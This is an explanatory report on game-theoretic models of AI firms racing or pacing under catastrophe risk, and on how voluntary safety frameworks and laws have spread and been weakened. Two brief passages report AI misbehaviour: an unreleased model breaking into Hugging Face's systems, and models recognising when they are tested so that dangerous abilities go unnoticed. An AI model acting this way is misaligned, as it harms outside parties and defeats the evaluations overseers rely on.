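The danger depends only on the more capable firm, and there is no risk while its capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster arrives if it has not happened yet, either stays constant or rises with the distance above the threshold. If the firms pause while above the threshold, the danger continues until the threshold rises to the more capable firm's level.

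Before any disaster, a firm with capability A earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where B is its rival's capability. Here α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits at rate r.

If both firms pace along the threshold forever, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without danger, and each firm's future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its initial profit rate. If both race, profits grow at the rate α − β until a disaster ends them, and each firm's future profits are worth 1/(r − (α − β) + h) times its initial profit rate. The effective hazard h is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the true hazard does.

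### Three ranges of danger

Racing together instead of pacing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of each firm's profits but also adds h to the hazard. Both firms therefore prefer pacing together only if h is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down too. Slowing down alone therefore benefits a firm only if h is greater than (1 − g)α. The firm must also be ahead, since otherwise its rival determines the hazard.

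In the paper's main example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 1/2, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9, and the table adds a lower and a higher hazard for comparison. The fourth column shows a leader that starts on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 over a rival that always races. The leader paces until its rival catches up, and then both race.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader slows alone | Equilibria |
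|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4348 | 0.4000 | 0.3890 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.4000 | 0.3396 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.3125 | 0.4000 | 0.3219 | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing, so they are in neither a coordination failure nor a prisoner's dilemma. A government could slow them by making them bear more of the harm, as it could with firms that release early because their liability is low.

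Between 0.5 and 1.0, the firms have a coordination problem. Both prefer pacing, but each does best by racing if its rival always races. This range has width (1 − g)β, so it is wider when a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits. If β were zero, the two cutoffs would be equal.

Above 1.0, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing in every situation is not, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Even then, the firms keep racing if capability is already far above the threshold, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

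The same problem can arise in the middle range. If the hazard is constant at 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, two firms that are level with each other will pause only if they are within about 0.06 of the threshold. Firms that raced from the threshold would pass that point after about 0.12 units of time. An industry could therefore have a safe equilibrium at first and lose it by waiting too long to pause.

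### Why a leader may not slow down alone

The figure of 0.3396 comes from a case where the leader has capability 0.20, exactly at the threshold, and its rival has capability 0.10. The leader slows to a speed of 0.5 while its rival continues at 1, so the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the rival's progress lowers it at the same rate, so the leader's profit stays flat. After discounting, the leader earns (1 − e^(−0.6))/3, or 0.1504, over this period.

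After a short period of safety, the leader has lost its lead. The two firms are level on the threshold, and both race. Racing is worth 0.3448 from that moment, or 0.1892 after discounting for the wait. The leader's total is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start.

If the rival paces after catching up, the later profits are worth 0.4 instead of 0.3448, and the leader's total rises to 0.3699, which makes the same slowdown worthwhile. The leader's decision depends on how its rival will behave after drawing level, so a leader may slow down even while its rival is still racing to catch up.

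In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait for it. Once they are level and at the threshold, both pace their development. The leader can therefore slow down alone in the safe equilibrium, and a fast-moving follower does not necessarily mean that pacing has failed.

### How the threat of a race can keep firms pacing

Firms can also sustain pacing with a simple threat. Both pace until either deviates, and then both race forever. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and no delay in observing each other, a firm that speeds up gets 0.3448 from the resulting race instead of 0.4 from pacing, so it has no reason to speed up.

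The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium in the middle range, so a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race too. The unsafe equilibrium therefore helps keep firms in the safe one. Below the lower cutoff, the threat deters neither firm because both would welcome a race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* extends this result to many other profit functions, provided a firm's own progress raises its profits fast enough relative to the danger. The threat can then sustain permanent pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every level of capability the firms will reach. Pacing that looks attractive today can therefore fail because the firms expect a later advance to be profitable enough to race for.

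An endless race is also a severe punishment for what may be a mistake, since real firms, unlike those in the model, might misread one another's progress. A rival might also doubt that the race would last forever, because after a brief departure both firms might earn more by agreeing to pace again. The pacing equilibrium described above avoids this problem because a follower races only until it has caught up.

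Firms that cooperate may not develop as safely as possible either. If a firm's own progress raises its profits faster than discounting and the hazard reduce their value (α > r + h), the firms may take turns racing, with each waiting while the other develops. Both can earn more this way than by pacing, although racing exposes them to disaster. Taking turns requires more patience than in the main example. It is an equilibrium, for instance, with a discount rate r of 1.2 and a constant hazard of 0.6.

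### Faster safety progress and more patient firms

Faster safety progress lets pacing firms advance more quickly, so they gain less by racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's values of α and β, racing is the only equilibrium if g is below 0.1. If g is between 0.1 and 0.55, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 0.55, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous by keeping racing firms closer to the threshold. The two economists prove that this never outweighs the first effect, provided that the hazard does not rise ever more steeply with distance. But safety progress may not remove the unsafe equilibrium. In the example, if each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

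Patient firms have more reason to pace because they give more weight to the later stages of a race, when the firms are furthest above the threshold. If the hazard is the same at every distance, patience does not change either cutoff.

### When rivals cannot see one another's progress

AI companies often use systems internally that outsiders have not seen. In an extension of the model, a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag L. A firm can therefore race for a time L before its rival responds, which gives it a lasting lead of (1 − g)L.

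The next table shows how this changes the example if the hazard is constant at 0.9. It compares a firm that always races with one that paces until it sees its rival race. Pacing has the higher expected value if the firm thinks the chance that its rival will pace is above the figure in the last column.

| Lag | Racing against a rival that paces until it finds out | Pacing against a secret racer | Confidence needed to pace |
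|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3448 | 0.3448 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.3602 | 0.3163 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.3722 | 0.2969 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 0.3892 | 0.2750 | 87% |
| 0.6 | 0.3996 | 0.2649 | Over 99% |
| 0.8 | 0.4061 | 0.2603 | Pacing is not an equilibrium |

Pacing together is worth 0.4 at any lag, so it stops being an equilibrium when secret racing becomes worth more than that. This happens at a lag of about 0.61. A firm whose secret race was never discovered would earn 1/a, where a = r − α + βg + h. If P is the value of pacing together and R the value of racing together, the longest lag at which pacing survives is

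L* = (1/a) ln[(1/a − R)/(1/a − P)].

In the example, a is 2.4 and 1/a is 0.4167. The longest lag that pacing can survive is very sensitive to the hazard: it is 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.35 at 0.8, and at 1.0 or above pacing survives any lag. These units are hard to convert into months. If one unit were a year, the longest lag at a hazard of 0.9 would be about seven months, but the firms would also have to be extremely impatient.

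Hidden progress undermines trust well before it removes the safe equilibrium. With no lag in detecting a rival's racing, a firm risks almost nothing by trying pacing, because it can return to racing as soon as its rival does. At lags above about 0.13, it needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will pace, so racing is risk-dominant. At lags above 0.61, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would gain by racing in secret.

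With any lag, racing together also remains an equilibrium, however great the danger. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival then has the higher capability. Great danger can therefore deter pacing firms from secretly racing without ensuring that firms start pacing.

Firms could shorten the lag by revealing their internal progress before they release a system. The paper suggests having an outside evaluator, such as the AI testing organisation METR, work inside the company. Systems in internal use can also be dangerous, which is a further reason for such access, but the paper's model leaves this out because it assumes unreleased systems are harmless.

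The tolerable delay may also shrink over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of computing power keep growing. In an illustrative case, computing power doubles every six months and one country starts six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed a year into the pause, it would take 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover the breach would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

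Inspectors don't have to catch every breach to deter one. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to a country, an undetected advance 3.2 and a detected one 1.0, so a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough. As the time available for detection shrinks, monitoring must become more intensive to maintain that chance. At the assumed monitoring cost, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9, and halving the cost extends this to month 31.8. The national payoffs are assumed without evidence, so these dates illustrate the problem and do not predict how long a real agreement would last.

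### When a firm that stops cannot restart

*Racing to Ruin*, which the same two economists published a month earlier, removes the threat of renewed racing. In its model, firms develop at a fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. The danger ends once both have stopped. A firm that stops must therefore rely on its rival wanting to stop too.

If each firm can see at once when the other stops, the two will not race endlessly. At some point, the danger becomes so great that a firm would stop even if its rival stayed where it was. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Both firms therefore stop by then, but never earlier than a monopolist would.

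In one example, two firms compete for shares of a prize, and the firm that is ahead gets the larger share. The prize grows by 30 per cent for each unit of a firm's own progress. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by 40 per cent per unit, with both growth rates compounding continuously. When the firms are level, a little more progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8. The hazard reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units, so both firms stop there. A firm whose rival had made no progress would stop after 1.9 units. Competition can therefore take the technology almost twice as far without causing an endless race.

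Endless racing can become an equilibrium again if firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped. In another example, racing forever is worth 1.18 to each firm, stopping together is worth 10, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74. Endless racing is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. Disaster occurs after one unit on average in a race, so news that slow would almost always come too late.

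Doubt about whether the rival will ever stop is more harmful. If news takes two units of time to arrive on average, disaster is certain when each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, the firms may either stop at once or race forever. At 50 per cent, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent. Firms need so little trust because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

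Faster news that a rival has stopped can make outcomes worse, unless the news is fast enough. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes longer than about 2.3 units on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than 0.56 units, a firm can safely stop first and expect a willing rival to follow quickly, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

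In the model with adjustable speeds, by contrast, a shorter lag always makes pacing easier to sustain. A firm that can restart has less need to wait for proof before slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh justify treating a stop as permanent by citing the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. That justification fits a company that closes a research programme better than one that delays its next model by a few months.

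### How much danger would deter three laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, discussed earlier, gives illustrative figures for how much danger it would take to slow a race. In November 2026, Gan modelled three laboratories over the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Each laboratory chooses what fixed share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

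Delay gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. Gan measures the net benefit by how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. Under a rule binding all three laboratories, a month's delay would be worthwhile to them if it reduced the hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory in a race would accept the same delay only for a reduction of 8.3 percentage points, about 33 times as much.

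| Reason to avoid a month's delay | Required cut in hazard |
|---|---|
| Profits arrive later | 0.25% |
| Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds | 0.50% |
| Rivals become more likely to win the commercial prize | 7.5% |
| Total | 8.3% |

Gan assumes that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research, then sets the strength of competition for the prize so that this is their best choice. The 8.3 per cent total is therefore inferred from assumed behaviour, and no one has measured it in the industry. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the requirement falls to 1.7 per cent. If that chance is below about 11.8 per cent, no strength of competition can make the assumed behaviour an equilibrium.

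The common rule that suits the laboratories best would lengthen the development period from 18 to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 6 per cent. If the rule could delay completion by only a year, the chance would be 47 per cent. If one laboratory adopted the 69-month pace alone, the other two would cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75 to 57 per cent, a reduction only 27 per cent as large as under the common rule.

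The laboratories could not sustain the common pace voluntarily, because each would gain by speeding up. They face a prisoner's dilemma, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can have a safe equilibrium. In Gan's model, the laboratories fix their research shares for the whole period, so none can threaten to speed up if another does. If real developers can see and answer one another's moves within weeks, the model probably understates how well they could keep to a common pace without enforcement. If they discover a rival's progress only when it is too late to respond, the fixed choice is a better approximation.

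Gan finds that complete openness would also remove the dilemma. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each would choose the pace that suited them all. Real open-source releases are much less open than this, since companies publish late and keep some work private.

### More firms, disputed danger and outsiders

The two-firm model may understate or overstate how hard it is for a larger industry to pace. Suppose a third firm joined the main example and harmed each rival's profits as much as the second does. Racing together would no longer increase anyone's profits (2 − 1 − 1 = 0), so all three firms would prefer to pace together at any level of danger. But a single firm that kept racing would expose the others, as in the weakest-link experiments, where larger groups usually fell to the lowest effort. Gan finds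 that racing is harder to deter when there are more laboratories. The hazard reduction that a laboratory requires to accept a month's delay rises from 5.0 per cent with two laboratories to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four.

The firms in these models also agree about the danger. If one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 and another at 0.3, the second expects to earn 0.4348 from a race and only 0.4 from pacing, so the threat of a race does not restrain it. A pact between the two therefore depends on the less worried firm. Shared evidence about the danger could do more to persuade that firm to join than a promise from its rival. Evidence that lowered the worried firm's estimate below 0.5 would have the opposite effect.

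The two-firm model assumes that safety advances at speed g without any effort from the firms. Real companies pay for much of this work and may free-ride on one another's research. More safety work may also encourage firms to race. When Gan raises the share of computing power that each laboratory spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing laboratories increase the share they spend on research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent, whereas it is about 4 per cent under a common rule with the same safety effort.

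An outsider that keeps racing limits how long the other firms can pace. If it starts half a year behind and the others slow to match safety, which advances at half of full speed, it catches up after a year. The leading firms could still gain from pacing together until then, because they would have a year without danger and the outsider would make the same progress anyway. In the main example with a constant hazard, each firm would give up 0.5 in profit growth to avoid a hazard of 0.9. A leader slowing alone would give up 1.0, which is more than the hazard.

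Outsiders may progress more slowly if they depend on the leaders' ideas. In Gan's model of two countries, about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from what it learns from the leader, so the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap if the leader halts. The follower would catch up sooner if it did more of its own research. With as much computing power as the leader, it would take 4.4 months.

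## The voluntary spread of AI safety frameworks since 2023

Safety frameworks offer some evidence of whether real developers will take on a costly safeguard before a law makes them, which models of racing firms cannot show. In these frameworks, developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. No law required the first ones, so their spread looks like gradual uptake. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025, most of them after promising to at a summit, and then the number stopped growing. Companies were more willing to publish a framework than to adopt the strictest commitments found in others. Promises to halt development, which could cost a firm the most, have become weaker and now depend partly on what rivals do.

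### Who published a framework and when

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks |
| March 2025 | 12 companies have published one |
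| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause about rivals |
| December 2025 | The number is still 12, out of 20 companies that have made the promise |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to pause |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds lower thresholds that trigger earlier action |
| August 2026 | OpenAI says that it is rewriting its framework |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 frameworks in March 2025, and METR's December update also listed 12. Besides the three pioneers, the publishers were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies that had made the Seoul promise but published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered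 only AI that runs on devices. Together, these companies are the 20 signatories, so every company on METR's list that published a framework had also made the promise.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, covers nine leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). By June 2026, five of them had safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), while Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had none.

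### What the three leading frameworks require

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Described in words, such as AI that could replace the company's whole research staff | Two levels, High and Critical | Critical levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
| Outside checks | Outside review of some risk reports and a yearly check of procedures | Outside tests of some models | Outside experts take part where the company thinks it appropriate |
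| Halting | Promised only in situations that depend on rivals | No release at High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk; at Critical, safeguards also required during development | No release until the company judges the remaining risk acceptable |

Anthropic has changed its policy the most. Its original commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Version 3.0 of the policy separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

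Smaller revisions both loosened and tightened requirements. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. But in April 2026 it authorized the trust that helps oversee the company to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

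OpenAI's 2025 revision also made testing for disinformation risks voluntary, according to Fortune (2025). Google DeepMind tightened some requirements in April 2026. It now tracks some risks earlier and sets a higher security standard against misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the company had in effect abandoned the promises to pause in earlier versions of its framework.

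Most thresholds still depend on judgement. In a comparison from the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons risks. A vague threshold makes it harder for rivals to tell whether a firm has kept its promise.

Outside testing is also less independent than the frameworks might suggest. The 2026 index found that almost no developer obtained a fully independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished.

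### Safeguards that depend on rivals

All three frameworks let a firm change its own safeguards in response to rivals' conduct. OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for doing so: the company must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

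Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues that some measures protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When deciding whether to release a dangerous model, the company may consider what other public models can do. It reasons that if those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also accept the same level of security that other developers apply to similar models.

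Anthropic makes three promises about competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it does at least as well.
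- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay.

Anthropic justifies the change with a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In an interview quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive gave the more commercial-sounding reason that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

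Such clauses create strategic complementarity. They can help a safe equilibrium form by making it less risky to adopt first. In the ten-firm example, a lone adopter loses $4.0 million a year. If its pledge lets it stop after a year in which no other firm adopts, it risks losing that amount once instead of every year.

The clauses can also deter competitors from weakening their safeguards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, each firm moves slowly because it expects that speeding up would start a race. OpenAI's clause could similarly deter a competitor that fears weaker safeguards at OpenAI, but not one that thinks they would pose little danger.

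Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead resembles the leader's strategy in the same model, which is to slow down until the rival catches up. Whether slowing down benefits the leader can depend on what the rival does next. Anthropic says what it will do if all its competitors are careful, but if one is careless, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

The safe outcome is fragile because the second promise binds Anthropic only if all its competitors produce strong evidence of their safety. Suppose that each competitor independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them succeed is 73 per cent with three competitors, 59 per cent with five and 39 per cent with nine. If even one fails, Anthropic is no longer bound, however careful the others have been. A promise that took effect when most competitors were careful would survive more failures, but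 it would expose Anthropic to the careless ones.

The same clauses can lead firms to weaken their safeguards together. Suppose three developers protect their models at level 4 on a five-level security scale and a fourth enters at level 2. If the three read a matching rule as permission to copy the least protected rival, they can all drop to level 2. Even if the fourth then leaves the industry, each of the three still matches the other two, so the rule permits them to stay at level 2. If OpenAI were one of the three, it could drop no further than level 3, because its clause requires it to stay more protective than the rival.

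The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that making safeguards depend on competitors encouraged a collective race to the bottom. The clauses do permit such a race, but firms under enough pressure would probably also abandon unconditional promises, as Anthropic did. OpenAI must at least announce any adjustment, which would give its competitors and critics a chance to respond.

### Whether careful firms start a race to the top

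Anthropic has long hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a careful firm's safety practices. This is a claim that firms' safety practices are strategic complements. The timing fits, since OpenAI published its framework within three months of Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind within eight. Google DeepMind's framework also cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

Anthropic and OpenAI had a common source for their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document separate from its original framework, says that the company's approach draws on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. Governments also held their first AI safety summit in November 2023, after Anthropic published its framework and before OpenAI did. Each company might therefore have published something like a framework even if the other had not.

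The Seoul summit probably explains most of the later growth. Three companies published frameworks in the eight months before it, and nine more in the ten months after. The signatories had agreed to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did so that month. Google DeepMind issued its second version on 4 February, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. The promise gave companies a shared date, somewhat like the "simultaneous adoption" that Haines had wanted for railway couplers, but set no penalty for missing it.

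By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, but no others did so for at least nine months. If each new framework had strongly encouraged another firm to publish, uptake should have continued. Imitation may still have played a role, because the remaining companies may have had higher costs or less dangerous models. But the pause suggests that the existing frameworks put too little pressure on these companies to make publication worthwhile.

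Companies evidently found it easier to publish a safety framework than to match the strictest parts of their competitors' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored each company's framework and calculated what a company would score if it adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers. That score was 51 per cent, almost triple the median, which must therefore be a little over 17 per cent. If companies had been quick to copy one another's best practices, the median would have been much closer to 51 per cent.

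The evidence of imitation is clearer for one practice, giving outside evaluators access to AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to have "employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that "we will do the same", as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports. Altman was responding directly to a competitor, but promising to admit evaluators is easier than admitting them. Amodei's call was also part of a proposal to slow the whole industry down, so he was not simply setting an example for other firms.

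Imitation can also lower standards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and one reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. But OpenAI had added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's retreat, so the retreat cannot have caused that change. Stronger competition may have led all four companies to weaken or drop their promises.

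New laws are another common cause. In May 2026, OpenAI published its governance framework to explain how its practices fitted legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that voluntary frameworks had themselves served as a foundation for those laws and for one in New York. Likewise, the railways had agreed on a standard coupler before Congress set a deadline for adopting automatic couplers. Voluntary adoption by only part of an industry can still make a later mandate easier to write.

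### How far companies kept their promises

The simplest measure of compliance is whether the Seoul signatories published a framework at all. By December 2025, ten months after the agreed deadline, 12 of the 20 (60 per cent) had published one. Stelling's team scored the frameworks' content and did not try to determine whether companies had kept their commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used a detailed scoring guide to assess the public disclosures of 16 companies against eight earlier commitments, from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was just over 50 per cent. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but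 published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the results measure visible compliance. Disclosure still matters for coordination, because competitors cannot respond to safeguards they don't know about.

The Future of Life Institute's grades are broader. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, most of it public, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The four companies without frameworks received a D− or an F. The institute could not check most of the companies' claims, and the experts chose their own weights for the indicators. The grades are therefore informed opinions about the companies' policies and practices and do not measure how often the companies kept their commitments.

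Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that industry commitments expanded in 2025, when 12 companies published or updated frameworks, but that most risk management remains voluntary. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The frameworks' thresholds are only as good as such tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that testing has become less reliable. Models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

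Companies do sometimes halt work. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold. The pause was consistent with OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards during development at the Critical level.

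OpenAI was also under pressure after an accident in July, when another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended some training for two weeks and put off its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the company's computing costs. By November, OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

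Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to selected users in September, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. The two companies may have influenced each other, but both had new models with dangerous abilities, which could explain their caution without imitation.

These delays show that a developer may stop some work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. They are weaker evidence that a developer would pause for long. A company may be willing to lose a few weeks after an embarrassing accident but not to stop for a year while competitors catch up.

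Security against theft has improved less. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most dangerous models reach roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reported in December 2026 that assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Stronger protection could slow the companies' research. Thieves can also turn to the least secure developer, so each company has less reason to pay for level 4 while the others remain below it.

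### When pledges spread by imitation

The Anh Han, who co-designed the race experiment described earlier, and colleagues modelled voluntary pledges in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). In the model, developers race for supremacy in some field and can move faster by taking risks. They tend to copy the strategies of those who earn more. Han and colleagues first found that punishing all risk-taking can leave society worse off, because some risks are worth taking for faster progress. They then let developers choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely, with penalties only for those who entered it and broke it. In every short race they considered, this led to outcomes that benefited society, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalties.

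A simpler game with invented payoffs shows why the penalty matters. Developers meet in pairs. Two safe developers earn 6 each and two unsafe ones earn 4 each. If only one is safe, it earns 2 and the other earns 8. An honest pledger acts safely towards anyone who has also made the pledge and unsafely towards everyone else. A false pledger makes the pledge but always acts unsafely.

| Earnings of | Against an honest pledger | Against a false pledger | Against a developer without a pledge |
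|---|---|---|---|
| An honest pledger | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A false pledger, no penalty | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| A false pledger, penalty of 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| A developer without a pledge | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If nobody makes false pledges, honest pledges can spread from very few developers. Two honest pledgers earn 6 when they meet and lose nothing against developers without a pledge, so others start to copy them. But without a penalty, false pledgers earn more than honest ones and replace them, until every developer acts unsafely again. A penalty above 2 reverses this. If inspectors catch only half of the breaches, the penalty must exceed 4.

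Today's frameworks contain the conditional part of such a pledge, but a company that breaks its voluntary framework faces no fixed penalty beyond damage to its reputation, and it can rewrite the framework. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Real developers also use the same models to compete with all their rivals, so they can't be careful towards one and careless towards another. A single careless competitor can therefore undo pledges that would have held between two developers alone.

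## Laws that set one date for all AI developers

Voluntary safety frameworks stopped spreading after 12 companies had adopted them. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have since set dates from which AI developers must follow safety rules or face fines. Congress set a similar deadline for American railways in 1893, but the AI laws leave developers more freedom to decide what to do. So far the AI laws have mostly bound companies that had already adopted some safety practices. Whether such laws lead other companies to adopt them depends on how many companies the laws cover and how strict they are. One argument for waiting is that a law can lock in a poor safety measure before anyone knows how well it works.

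### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks, to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced models must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

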